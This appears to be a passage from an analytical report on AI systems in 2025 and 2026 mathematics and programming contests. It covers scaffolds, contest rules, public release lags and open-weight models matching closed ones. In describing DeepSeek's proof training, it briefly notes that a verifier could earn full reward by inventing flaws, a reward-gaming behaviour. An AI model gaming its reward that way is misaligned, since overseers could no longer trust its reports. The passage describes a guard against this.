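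The public also didn't have the best scaffold in July 2025. Dang and colleagues published it in 2026, after studying why the earlier loop failed. During the olympiad, a customer with unlimited money could have bought the computation but not the scaffold, so training accounted for only part of Google's practical lead.

OpenAI never released its olympiad model's scores on a shared set of proof problems, so none of these comparisons include that model. The estimated split between training and other factors therefore applies only to Google.

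## The 2025 programming contests, scored by machine

Computers score the programming contests, so outsiders can trust an unreleased model's score more readily than they can at the mathematical olympiad, and can more easily compare it with a public model's score. OpenAI entered three such contests between July and September 2025, and Google announced a result in one of them. In the last, the ICPC World Finals, OpenAI ran both a public model and an experimental one.

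### What automatic judging settles

The organisers' computer runs each program on test inputs that the contestants haven't seen. At the ICPC World Finals, a program earns credit only if it passes every test within limits on time and memory. The IOI splits each problem into subtasks that carry separate points. Suppose a problem asks for the shortest route through a road network. A program that tries every route can handle ten towns but would run out of time on a thousand, so it earns only the points for small networks.

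Vals AI, a company that tests public models on IOI problems, lists standardised automatic grading as one of the contest's advantages. A faulty program can occasionally pass a finite set of tests, but the grader runs every contestant's program on the same tests.

The tests check only the finished program. They can't show whether one copy of a model wrote it or ten thousand did, how much hardware the company used, or whether a person helped choose it. Google's announcement, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025), acknowledges that the ICPC confirmed its solutions were complete and accepted but did not review the system, the process or the underlying model. The IMO had made much the same reservation about the proofs.

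Rules written for people can also affect machines quite differently. The IOI allows 50 submissions per problem, and contestants face three problems in five hours on each of two days. No student could submit a new program every two minutes, which is what using the full allowance would take, so the limit hardly matters to them. A system with thousands of drafts can use all 50 submissions and get a score for each, and much of the engineering in the AI entries went into choosing which 50 programs to submit.

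### Second place at AtCoder

The AtCoder heuristic final began in Tokyo on 16 July 2025, three days before OpenAI announced its olympiad result. AtCoder (2025) named OpenAI as a sponsor of the event and advertised an exhibition match, "Humans vs AI", between the finalists and an OpenAI system.

Contestants had ten hours for one optimisation problem. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that has entered AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, says the problems in those contests resemble industrial ones such as logistics and factory scheduling. In a delivery problem, for instance, any plan that delivers every parcel would be valid and shorter routes would score better, but nobody would know the shortest possible route.

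According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants could resubmit without penalty after waiting five minutes, and the ranking shown during the contest was provisional. AtCoder then ran each contestant's last valid submission on fresh inputs to get the final ranking, so nobody could win just by tuning a program to the provisional tests. The waiting time limited each contestant to about 120 submissions, but contestants could test programs privately, and a company can run far more of those tests than a person.

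OpenAI's model came second. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it ran for the full ten hours without human help. It started strongly, lost the lead, and caught up before a competitor known as Psyho overtook it at the last moment. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) identifies him as the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak and says the model led for most of the contest. It finished ahead of the other 11 human finalists. Dębiak used to work at OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025).

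Before the contest, a reader of AtCoder's notice asked whether OpenAI would enter its public models or an internal one. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not say afterwards which model it had used. heise online calls the model "specially adapted", while Tworek stressed that it came from the same training system as the olympiad model. Both could be right, since a company can use a general training system to make a model for one purpose.

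The sponsorship is less worrying because a machine awarded the points. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI entered only the division where it had a good chance. AtCoder's finals also have an algorithmic division with exact answers, and Understanding AI says OpenAI's models weren't good enough for it in 2025. An OpenAI system won both divisions a year later.

No public model ran in the Tokyo final, so the result can't show how far OpenAI's model was ahead of public ones. The nearest comparison came in December, when Sakana AI's agent, which used several companies' frontier models, finished first among 804 participants in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. That contest was open to anyone, so winning it is probably easier than beating 11 of the 12 invited finalists. Still, an outside company had achieved a comparable kind of result within five months, using about $1,300 of computation.

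### Sixth place at the informatics olympiad

The 2025 IOI took place in Sucre, Bolivia, from 27 July to 3 August. IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record that one AI company competed on site under supervision. Four others took part remotely, and the IOI's president told delegates that the extent of human intervention in those entries "could not be guaranteed". All five had to wait a week before announcing results.

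OpenAI competed in the online track, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), so it was presumably one of the four. It was also one of the IOI's new sponsors. When delegates asked how much the AI companies were paying to take part, officials would not give exact figures. Several delegates were angry about the lack of transparency, though a solid majority in a straw poll said they were "mostly okay" with going ahead.

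OpenAI's system scored 533.29 out of 600, above the gold threshold of 438.30. Only five of the 330 human contestants did better. Hsu said it also beat the other AI entrants. The system had the same limits as the students, five hours each day and 50 submissions per problem, and OpenAI said it had no internet access.

The entry used several general-purpose models to write candidate programs, and a light scaffold chose among these using another model and a simple rule. Brown said the best of the models was the one that had reached gold at the IMO, and that OpenAI had used it unmodified because it did well in internal tests of both programming and mathematics.

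Brown's claim goes further than Tworek's remark about a shared training system. If Brown is right, a model that the public knew only for its proofs was also OpenAI's strongest model in programming contests, which is good evidence against the suspicion that it was narrowly specialized. But the ranking comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the company did not say how many of the 533 points each model earned.

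### How OpenAI did it in 2024

The score was much higher than the previous year's. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the company's 2024 entry, o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra reinforcement learning on programming. o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal.

In the 2024 scaffold, the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote test inputs, and the scaffold grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. The scaffold ranked the groups by a learned measure of quality and by their mistakes on the tests, then submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups. OpenAI tuned the ranking on problems from earlier IOIs.

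Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156 points on average, so the scaffold added 57. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the score would have been 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the scaffold didn't select enough of them.

OpenAI later ran its next model, o3, on the same problems, sampling 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. Even with this crude rule, o3 scored 395.64. During training, it had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but obviously correct program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one, so training had in effect replaced part of the scaffold. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, but says that o3's training data ended before the contest and that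 a search found none of the problems in it.

In 2025, OpenAI again used a light scaffold, which suggests that most of the rise from the 49th to the 98th percentile came from better models. But the company didn't publish how many programs it generated, so some of the gain could have come from more computation.

### An open-weight model with 5,000 attempts

By October 2025, a team at the chip company Nvidia had reached a gold-medal score on the same IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. OpenAI itself had released the model in August, within days of the contest, so it is very unlikely to have trained on the solutions. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, call their scaffold GenCluster. It borrows heavily from OpenAI's 2024 design and handles each subtask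 in four stages:

1. The model writes 5,000 programs, and the scaffold throws out any that don't compile.
2. The model writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The scaffold keeps an input if at least three quarters of the checkers accept it, until it has 100 inputs. It then runs the candidates on these and groups those whose outputs all match.
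3. Each group enters a tournament, represented by the program with the longest reasoning behind it. It meets ten randomly chosen opponents, and the model judges which program in each pair is better. The scaffold ranks the groups by wins.
4. The scaffold submits programs from the highest-ranked groups in turn, starting with the hardest subtask, and stops working on a subtask once it has full marks. It never exceeds 50 submissions per problem.

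The second stage works because correct programs produce the same outputs, at least when a problem has only one right output for each input. Wrong programs can fail in many different ways. If 20 of the 5,000 programs are correct, they should all end up in one group, so the model has to identify that group instead of a single correct program among thousands.

GenCluster scored 446.75 points. The table compares its scores on the six problems with those of OpenAI's entry, the contest winner and the best silver medallist, as Samadi and colleagues list them.

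| Problem | OpenAI | GenCluster | Winner | Best silver medallist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Triple Peaks | 75.29 | 87.66 | 100 | 44.83 |
| World Map | 93 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Festival | 100 | 82 | 100 | 82 |
| Migrations | 65 | 22.09 | 91.23 | 72.89 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100 | 83 | 100 | 37 |
| Total | 533.29 | 446.75 | 591.23 | 436.72 |

GenCluster did better than OpenAI's entry on Triple Peaks. It finished 87 points behind overall, and about half of that deficit came from Migrations.

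The tournament scored almost 150 points more than random choice among the same 5,000 programs per subtask, which scored 300.10. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the tournament's top 50 groups. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, and ranking the groups by size scored 299.87. On an easy problem, the most common output is usually right, but on a hard one most of the programs are wrong, and some of the largest groups probably share the same mistake.

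Generating more programs also raised the score, which averaged 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask and passed the gold threshold by only 8 points with 5,000. Samadi and colleagues ran the 5,000-program version just once, and another run could easily have ended in silver. A slight variation that ranked groups by the average mark the model gave them, instead of by wins, scored 441.11.

The whole run took about 14.6 billion tokens, half for writing programs and half for judging them in the tournament. Writing each program took around 37,000 tokens on average. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, the run would cost about $7,300, which is a lot for six problems but affordable for a university group or a small company.

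OpenAI hasn't published how many programs it generated per subtask, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. If it generated thousands, as GenCluster did, then its 87-point lead is a reasonable measure of the advantage from its better models and selection. If it generated only about 50, the comparison should be with GenCluster's score at that number, 332 points, and the lead was about 200. Brown's description of a light scaffold doesn't establish that the number was small, because a light scaffold can still choose among thousands of programs.

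Smaller models soon reached the same level. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that a model using only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time scored 439.28 points on the 2025 IOI problems, less than one point above the gold threshold. The model worked in up to 50 rounds per subtask, with 40 candidate programs in each. The same report identifies DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a much larger Chinese model, as the first open-weight model to reach gold level at the IMO, the IOI and the ICPC World Finals. Nvidia's small model appeared in March 2026, when solutions had been online for months, so contamination is a greater concern than for GenCluster.

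### Google and OpenAI at the ICPC World Finals

On 4 September 2025 in Baku, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Teams with the same number of solutions rank by total time. Each solved problem adds the minute at which the team solved it, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected submission on it. Rejected submissions on unsolved problems add no time. According to CPHOF (2025), an archive of contest results, St Petersburg State University won with 11 problems. The University of Tokyo came second with 10 problems in 1,116 minutes.

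Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, also solved 10 problems, with a total time of 677 minutes, which would have put it second. It took part remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems in the first 45 minutes, two more within three hours, and none after that. Lin and Cheng say that several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran code and tests, and revised their programs based on all the attempts.

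One of the ten was Problem C, which no university team solved. In it, a network of ducts carries liquid to several reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the task is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. The last reservoir to fill determines the time, so the aim is to maximize the smallest flow into any reservoir.

Gemini gave each reservoir a weight that represents its priority. For any fixed weights, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the duct settings with the largest weighted total flow. The minimax theorem then links this easier problem to the original one:

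max over settings of the smallest flow = min over weights of the largest weighted flow

Suppose one unit of liquid can be split in any way between two equal reservoirs. With weights p and 1 − p, the largest weighted flow comes from sending everything to the reservoir with the larger weight, so it equals the larger of p and 1 − p. Its minimum is one half, when p is one half. By the theorem, the largest possible value of the smaller flow is also one half, which is correct because splitting the liquid equally is best.

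In the actual problem, the largest weighted flow forms a bowl-shaped curve or surface as the weights change, so Gemini could find the lowest point with nested ternary searches. A ternary search compares the values at two points inside a range, discards the part that can't contain the minimum, and repeats.

This is a more inventive solution than anything in the five olympiad proofs, although the minimax theorem is well known. The students' failure to solve Problem C is weaker evidence of its difficulty than it might seem. A copy of the scoreboard from ICPC (2025) shows that the teams ranked 7th to 13th each solved nine problems and never submitted anything for Problem C. The winners' row, which pykello reproduces in *49th ICPC World Finals Results*, has no submission for it either. Unlike a system that can work on all 12 problems at once, three students sharing one computer have to decide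 which ones to leave alone. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* later solved 10 of the 12, including Problem C, but failed on Problems B and G.

OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, OpenAI said that it competed in an on-site AI track and that the contest's local judge assessed its submissions at the same time and in the same way as the teams'. The models received the same PDF problem files as the teams. Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI told Willison that the models could compile and test code but had no internet access. These conditions were closer to the students' than the IOI entry's were, though OpenAI published nothing about the hardware it used or how many programs its entry generated.

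### What GPT-5 contributed

OpenAI's ICPC entry combined GPT-5, publicly available since August, with an experimental reasoning model. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that both models generated solutions and the experimental one selected which to submit. GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, each on the first submission. The experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth submission. OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the contest.

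Companies rarely report how a public model and an unreleased one did in the same contest, under the same conditions and with an outside judge. At the ICPC, GPT-5's solutions alone would have matched the winners' total of 11 problems, and the experimental model's programs added one more. On this evidence, a publicly available model had nearly reached the top of the contest.

The selection makes the comparison less clean. Rohaninejad wrote that the entry used no "bespoke test-time harness", but one model choosing among the answers of two is still a scaffold, even if nobody built it for this contest. The experimental model also did something for GPT-5 that an ordinary user would have had to do in another way. How much this helped depends on how often GPT-5's programs were right:

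- If one in three was right, GPT-5 could have submitted them in random order and had an average of two rejections per problem. That would have added 40 minutes to its time on each problem, or 440 minutes over all 11. It would still have solved all 11, though it might have lost the tie-break with St Petersburg.
- If only one in a hundred was right, random submission would have meant about 1,100 rejected programs in five hours. The experimental model's judgement would then have been essential, and GPT-5 alone would probably have solved fewer problems.

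Even in the second case, GPT-5 might have managed without help by testing its own programs and discarding those that failed. The first case seems closer to the truth for most of the problems, because GPT-5 was a strong programmer and many student teams could solve nine of the 12. But OpenAI didn't publish the success rates, so GPT-5's 11 is best read as the most it could have scored alone with the same computation.

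The split also doesn't show the experimental model's own score. OpenAI counted GPT-5's correct answers but reported only one problem for the experimental model, which generated solutions to the other problems too and may have solved all or only some of them. In the statement, Rohaninejad didn't say whether this was the model from the IMO and the IOI.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* says the experimental model solved the final problem after GPT-5 had struggled with it. The outlet's later article, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), adds that no human team solved it. That can be true only if the final problem was Problem C, because St Petersburg, the winning team, solved all the others. If it was Problem G, St Petersburg had solved it too, two minutes before the end.

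The eight rejected submissions show that the experimental model did not judge its own work perfectly. They don't contradict Wei's statement that the olympiad model "knew" it had no solution to the sixth IMO problem, because submitting doubtful programs was sensible at the ICPC. The IMO allows one chance per problem, while a wrong program at the ICPC adds at most 20 minutes to the penalty time, and OpenAI needed only the twelfth solution to finish ahead of everyone. The rejections do show that OpenAI's system benefited from the contest's feedback on its hardest problem, which it could not have done with a proof.

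GPT-5 had done much worse in mathematics. In MathArena's test, it finished 19 points behind OpenAI's olympiad model, though some of that gap may be due to MathArena's small budget. A difference between the two fields is also to be expected from how companies train models, because programs are far easier to score automatically than proofs.

A contest with 12 problems also limits a better model's lead over one that solves 11 to a single problem. The experimental model might have been only slightly better than GPT-5 or able to solve ten more problems as hard as the last.

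## How long the public waited

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google could use the two gold-medal systems when the companies announced them on 19 and 21 July 2025. There are three reasonable definitions of when the wait ended. The strictest is when each company offered the same model. The second is when each company offered any model that does as well, since customers who want a proof don't care which model writes it. The third is when an open-weight model reached the same score, because after that no single company could decide who had access.

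| End of the wait | OpenAI, days from 19 July | Google, days from 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| The same model becomes public | Never, as far as is known | Never, as far as is known |
| The company has a public model that does as well | 145 if GPT-5.2 qualifies | 136 if the December Deep Think qualifies, otherwise about 205 |
| An open-weight model does as well | 131 | 129 |

The dates for open-weight models are the most certain and the earliest. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a gold-medal score for a publicly downloadable model before OpenAI or Google had released a likely replacement for its July system.

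These figures are for models used only with the software their developers published for them. If Huang and Yang's results with Gemini 2.5 Pro are sound, outsiders willing to write their own scaffold may not have had to wait at all, though few customers would have built one.

### What OpenAI promised

In his announcement, Wei ruled out releasing a model at this level for "several months". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "many months" in a post that a reader quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Altman added that OpenAI would use the model's new research techniques in future models. Neither man gave a release date, and both were mainly lowering expectations for GPT-5, which came out on 7 August.

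The next day, Tworek wrote that a public release was possible by the end of the year, according to The Decoder. In his next known statement, in November, he said that OpenAI was still developing a much better version and that it would come out in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. Gary Marcus asked whether the model would replace the GPT-5 series or be a specialist model. Tworek replied that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model, and that this one would fix only some of the limitations of current language models.

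By November, OpenAI was planning to release a successor, and the July model would probably never come out. The expected release date had also become vaguer, since "the coming months" could easily run into spring 2026. OpenAI did wait several months, as it had said it would.

### Whether GPT-5.2 was the successor

GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, 145 days after the olympiad announcement and within Tworek's original window. OpenAI published two posts about it that day, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025). Neither mentions the olympiad model or gives an IMO score, and OpenAI does not seem to have said since which release inherited the July work. The missing score is some evidence that GPT-5.2 did not, because the launch post lists dozens of test results and a gold-medal score would have been an obvious one to include.

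GPT-5.2 was clearly better at mathematics than GPT-5.1. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check, the Thinking version of GPT-5.2 solved 40.3 percent of the first three tiers, up from 31.0 percent for GPT-5.1. On the fourth and hardest tier, the score rose only from 12.5 to 14.6 percent. The more expensive Pro version did much better on that tier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that it solved 15 of 48 problems in a test by Epoch AI, including four that no model had solved before. But all these problems have short answers, while the ability that OpenAI called new in July was writing proofs.

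OpenAI's science post describes researchers who wanted to know whether more data always improves a standard estimate of the spread of a bell curve when the curve's mean is known. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro this open problem without an outline or intermediate steps, and it wrote a proof that they and outside experts checked. It then extended the result to higher dimensions. A model that can do this is good at proofs, but one selected success doesn't show how often it succeeds.

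The 30 hard proof problems from Google's benchmark give a more direct comparison. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports that human experts graded GPT-5.1 at 7.1 percent, GPT-5 Pro at 28.6 percent and GPT-5.2 Thinking at 35.7 percent. GPT-5.2 was a real improvement but still scored 30 points below Google's July system. It was about level with the public version of Deep Think from August, which Google put at bronze level on the 2025 olympiad. A single answer from GPT-5.2 Thinking would probably have earned about a bronze too. GPT-5.2 Pro may well be better, but Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a list of published scores on these problems, has no entry for it.

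The release date is also weak evidence because OpenAI had another reason to hurry. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had declared a "code red" amid concerns that it was falling behind Google and Anthropic. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, said the company had moved more resources to ChatGPT as a result. Competition could therefore explain a December launch whether or not the olympiad work was ready.

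Later models would fit Tworek's November promise at least as well as GPT-5.2. Epoch AI lists release dates of 5 March 2026 for GPT-5.4 and 23 April for GPT-5.5, which would make the lag 229 or 278 days. Some of the July techniques probably went into GPT-5.2, given Altman's statement about future models and the higher proof scores. But there is no good evidence that GPT-5.2 as sold could do what the olympiad model did, so 145 days should be treated as the shortest plausible lag for OpenAI.

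### Google's versions of Deep Think

Google moved faster, but most people got a weaker system. On 1 August, 11 days after its announcement, it gave the full gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics. The same day, Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* announced a faster variation for subscribers to its Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*).

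The released model was easy to confuse with the one that won the gold medal. Google's Logan Kilpatrick first announced that the gold-medal model was now available to subscribers, then posted a correction calling the released model a variation for daily use. Willison preserved the exchange. Anyone who saw only the first post would have thought the public had waited 11 days for the gold-medal model.

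Google rated the subscriber version at bronze level on the 2025 problems in its own evaluation. Bronze that year covered scores from 19 to 27, so this version scored 8 to 16 points below the gold system. In its post, Google doesn't give the exact score or name the graders.

In tests reported by Luong and colleagues, the lighter version scored 71.8 percent on the short-answer problems, compared with 80.0 percent for the full system, and 83.8 percent on the easier proofs, compared with 89.0 percent. The gap grew to 28 points only on the hard proofs. The difference would have been noticeable to a mathematician with a difficult problem, but hardly to most subscribers.

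Outsiders also had trouble testing Deep Think. Subscribers got a fixed number of prompts a day. In August, Google said that in the coming weeks it would let trusted testers use Deep Think through its API, which lets other programs send questions to a model. In February 2026, Google offered Deep Think through the API to selected researchers, engineers and companies, and said this was the first time it had done so. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google paid for, found the public version useful as a research assistant but limited in creativity.

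When Google announced its ICPC result on 17 September, Breuer (2025) still called the subscriber version "lightweight" in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*.

Gemini 3 Deep Think followed on 4 December, 136 days after the olympiad announcement. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) wrote that it built on the versions that had reached gold, but gave no olympiad score for it. It usually took a few minutes to answer, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* (2025), whereas the July system took hours. Wizwand lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at 76.7 percent on the hard proofs, compared with 65.7 percent for the July system, but doesn't specify whether this was the December version or a later one.

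The first explicit claim came with an upgrade in February 2026, about 205 days after the announcement. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* states that the new subscriber version reaches gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. This is plausible, since Luong and Mirrokni reported gains over the July system. But Google did not say who graded the proofs, and solutions had been online for nearly seven months, so contamination could have helped. The December model may have been just as good. If so, Google released a gold-level model 136 days after the announcement but did not claim that level for a released model until about 70 days later.

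### Open-weight models at gold level

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, describes it as a specialist mathematical model with 685 billion parameters, a 689-gigabyte download and a licence that allows almost any use. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the website that hosts the model, wrote in a post quoted by Longport that he knew of no earlier chatbot or API at this level.

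The accompanying paper explains in detail how DeepSeek scored proofs for training, which OpenAI and Google have kept to themselves. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 proof problems from an olympiad forum and had an earlier model write proofs. Experts gave a sample of these proofs a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. They trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's mark. The closer its prediction, the higher its reward.
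3. A verifier could earn the full reward by predicting the right mark and inventing the flaws. They therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on this too.
4. They trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's mark from the verifier counted for 76 percent of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment for 24 percent.

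Under DeepSeek's method, a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the model's own assessment identifies the real flaws, and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The model therefore gets the highest reward for solving the problem, but when it can't, it gets more for acknowledging failure than for claiming success. Wei reported that OpenAI's model acknowledged failure on Problem 6. OpenAI may have produced this behaviour in a completely different way, but DeepSeek showed that a published method could produce something similar.

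As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and checked the flaws it reported. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training.

The model needed a great deal of computation to reach gold. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques from the checks and wrote a new version for every pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks, so a hard problem could take more than 8,000 proofs. Anyone could download the model on 27 November, but few people could afford to run it this way.

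DeepSeek's own experts marked the best proofs and gave full marks for Problems 1 to 5, a total of 35. Their marking is weaker evidence than the IMO coordinators' marking of Google's proofs, and the model came out four months after the solutions. The hard proof problems are a useful second check because Google had published them only that month. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9 percent on them, again marked by DeepSeek's experts, and Wizwand lists a reproduction at 57.7 percent. Google's July system scored a little higher than both, at 65.7 percent, so DeepSeek had come close to matching it on new problems too.

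DeepSeek released a general-purpose model at the same level a few days later, on 1 December. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a version called DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which borrowed methods from the specialist model, scored 35 points on the 2025 olympiad and 492 points on the 2025 IOI problems, enough for tenth place in the IOI, and solved 10 of the 12 ICPC problems. In March 2026, Nvidia's small model reached 35 points on the same olympiad with less than a twentieth of DeepSeekMath-V2's parameters, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. A single grader, who had won gold at the 2015 IMO, marked its proofs.

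DeepSeek caught up without having a better model overall. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5, about the same as the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and below GPT-5's 150.0. Gold on the 2025 problems seems to have depended more on a good way of training on proofs and plenty of computation than on having the best general model. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. DeepSeek took only slightly longer than that to match systems that were not for sale.

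### Reasons for the delay

Tworek said the wait was because public releases now need a high level of polish. OpenAI's July proofs did lack polish, which is a reason to keep the model out of ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain why no outside mathematician could try it. Google gave its full system to mathematicians within 11 days, and OpenAI could have offered its rough model to a similar group.

Google said it offered a lighter version for speed, since the full system took hours on a hard problem. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives unusually clear evidence of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. To reduce cost and waiting time, DeepSeek trained its standard model with tighter limits on reasoning length than it used for Speciale. On Google's short-answer problems, Speciale scored 84.5 percent with about 45,000 tokens per problem, while the standard model scored 78.3 percent with 27,000. Gemini 3 Pro scored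 83.3 percent with 18,000, so long reasoning isn't the only way to get a good score.

A company can charge more for a model that is too expensive to give to every user. OpenAI's API price for GPT-5.2 Pro was $168 per million tokens of output, 12 times the price of ordinary GPT-5.2, and the earlier GPT-5 Pro cost $120. OpenAI evidently expected some customers to pay for expensive answers. It may not have had enough chips to sell hours of thinking at any reasonable price, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how much computation the olympiad model used.

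Unfinished research is probably the best explanation for OpenAI's delay. Altman and Tworek both described the July model as work that would lead to later models. If a much better version was coming within months, preparing the July model for release would have been a poor use of time. But almost any unreleased model could be described this way, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much work remained.

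Safety testing accounts for a small part of Google's delay. According to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra Users* (2025), the testing began when Gemini 3 launched and ended with the December release. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, so testing took up 16 of the 136 days.

Companies may also have reasons for waiting that they are less likely to disclose, such as keeping competitors from training on a model's proofs. Cost and unfinished work could plausibly explain the whole delay, but there isn't enough public information to rule out such motives.

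### The time before the announcement

The lag starts at the announcement because that is the first date outsiders can establish, though the company may have had the ability earlier. OpenAI's team described a two-month push to Sequoia Capital. Counting from the start of that push would add about 60 days, making OpenAI's shortest plausible lag around 205 days, but the model was still improving during that time.

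Because the IMO is held once a year, the public may wait longer for a model than the time between its contest result and its release. A company that had a gold-level model in September could not demonstrate this on new IMO problems until the following July. It could use other tests in the meantime, but outsiders would not see the results unless the company published them.

The lag also depends on how soon a company announces its result. If OpenAI had said nothing in July and had announced a gold-medal score for GPT-5.2 on the day it released that model, the measured lag would have been zero, but the public would have waited just as long. OpenAI looks slow partly because it announced its result within days of getting it.

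After the lag ends, the company may still have a better system than the public can use. By March 2026, subscribers had been able to use a gold-level Deep Think for about a month. By then, according to Aigazine, an internal Google research system called Aletheia had scored 91.9 percent on the hard proof problems, 15 points more than the score listed for Deep Think.

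## The 2026 contests, when public models also earned full marks

The 2026 mathematical olympiad was held in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July. By then anyone could use a gold-level model, so an experimental model had to score well above gold to show a lead. Two company entries did so with full marks, but public models matched that score on the same problems within days.

### The officially graded entries

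Celia, from Huawei, and dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), each scored 42 out of 42, according to the Agence France-Presse report *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, published by GMA News. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. Both systems finished 13 points above the gold cutoff of 29, whereas OpenAI's and Google's systems scored exactly the cutoff in 2025.

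The companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the proofs went to the IMO's organisers for grading.

These rules dealt with several complaints from the year before, when no formal agreement covered AI entries and OpenAI chose its own graders. *IMO 2025* had recommended controlled tests, with conditions set and published by someone outside the AI companies. In Shanghai, the organisers decided when a company saw the problems, how long it had and how many points it got. A company could no longer spend three days on a hard problem, as Google had in 2024, and still have the solution count. The ban on human help is harder to enforce, because graders see only the finished proofs.

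The rules seem to have let entrants choose their own scaffolds and tools. RedNote's AI laboratory, dots studio, says it built an internal program around a branch of its model (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*). The program generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The organisers certified the result, so they evidently allowed this. OpenAI's 2025 model, by contrast, worked without tools. Dots studio promised a full technical report within a week of releasing its model in August, but the report had not appeared by 17 August. The amount of computation behind the perfect score is unknown, as it was for the 2025 systems.

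It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google entered, since neither seems to have announced an officially graded score. According to IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*, OpenAI sponsored the IMO Association and gave every gold medallist a year of ChatGPT Pro. Both companies had little to gain from entering, since full marks would only have matched a social media company's score and anything less would have been embarrassing.

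RedNote released a model, but not the one that earned the perfect score at the olympiad. On 22 July, Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0 was still in beta and that the company would open-source it "in the near future". On 14 August, dots studio published the weights of dots3-note Preview under a licence that permits commercial use. Van Weelie points out that a branch of this model inside the internal program earned the 42 points, so the released version should not be credited with them. Dots studio's description of the download, *dots3-note-prev*, does not mention the olympiad. Anyone with a machine with eight suitable GPUs can run the model, but they would have to write the scaffold themselves.

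### Public models on the same six problems

Customers could already use other models that did as well as RedNote's. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Axiom Math, plus Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to GMA News, he wrote on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42 and that the frontier of AI had moved "well past IMO math". The report doesn't name a grader or describe his set-up, so the test is weak evidence by itself.
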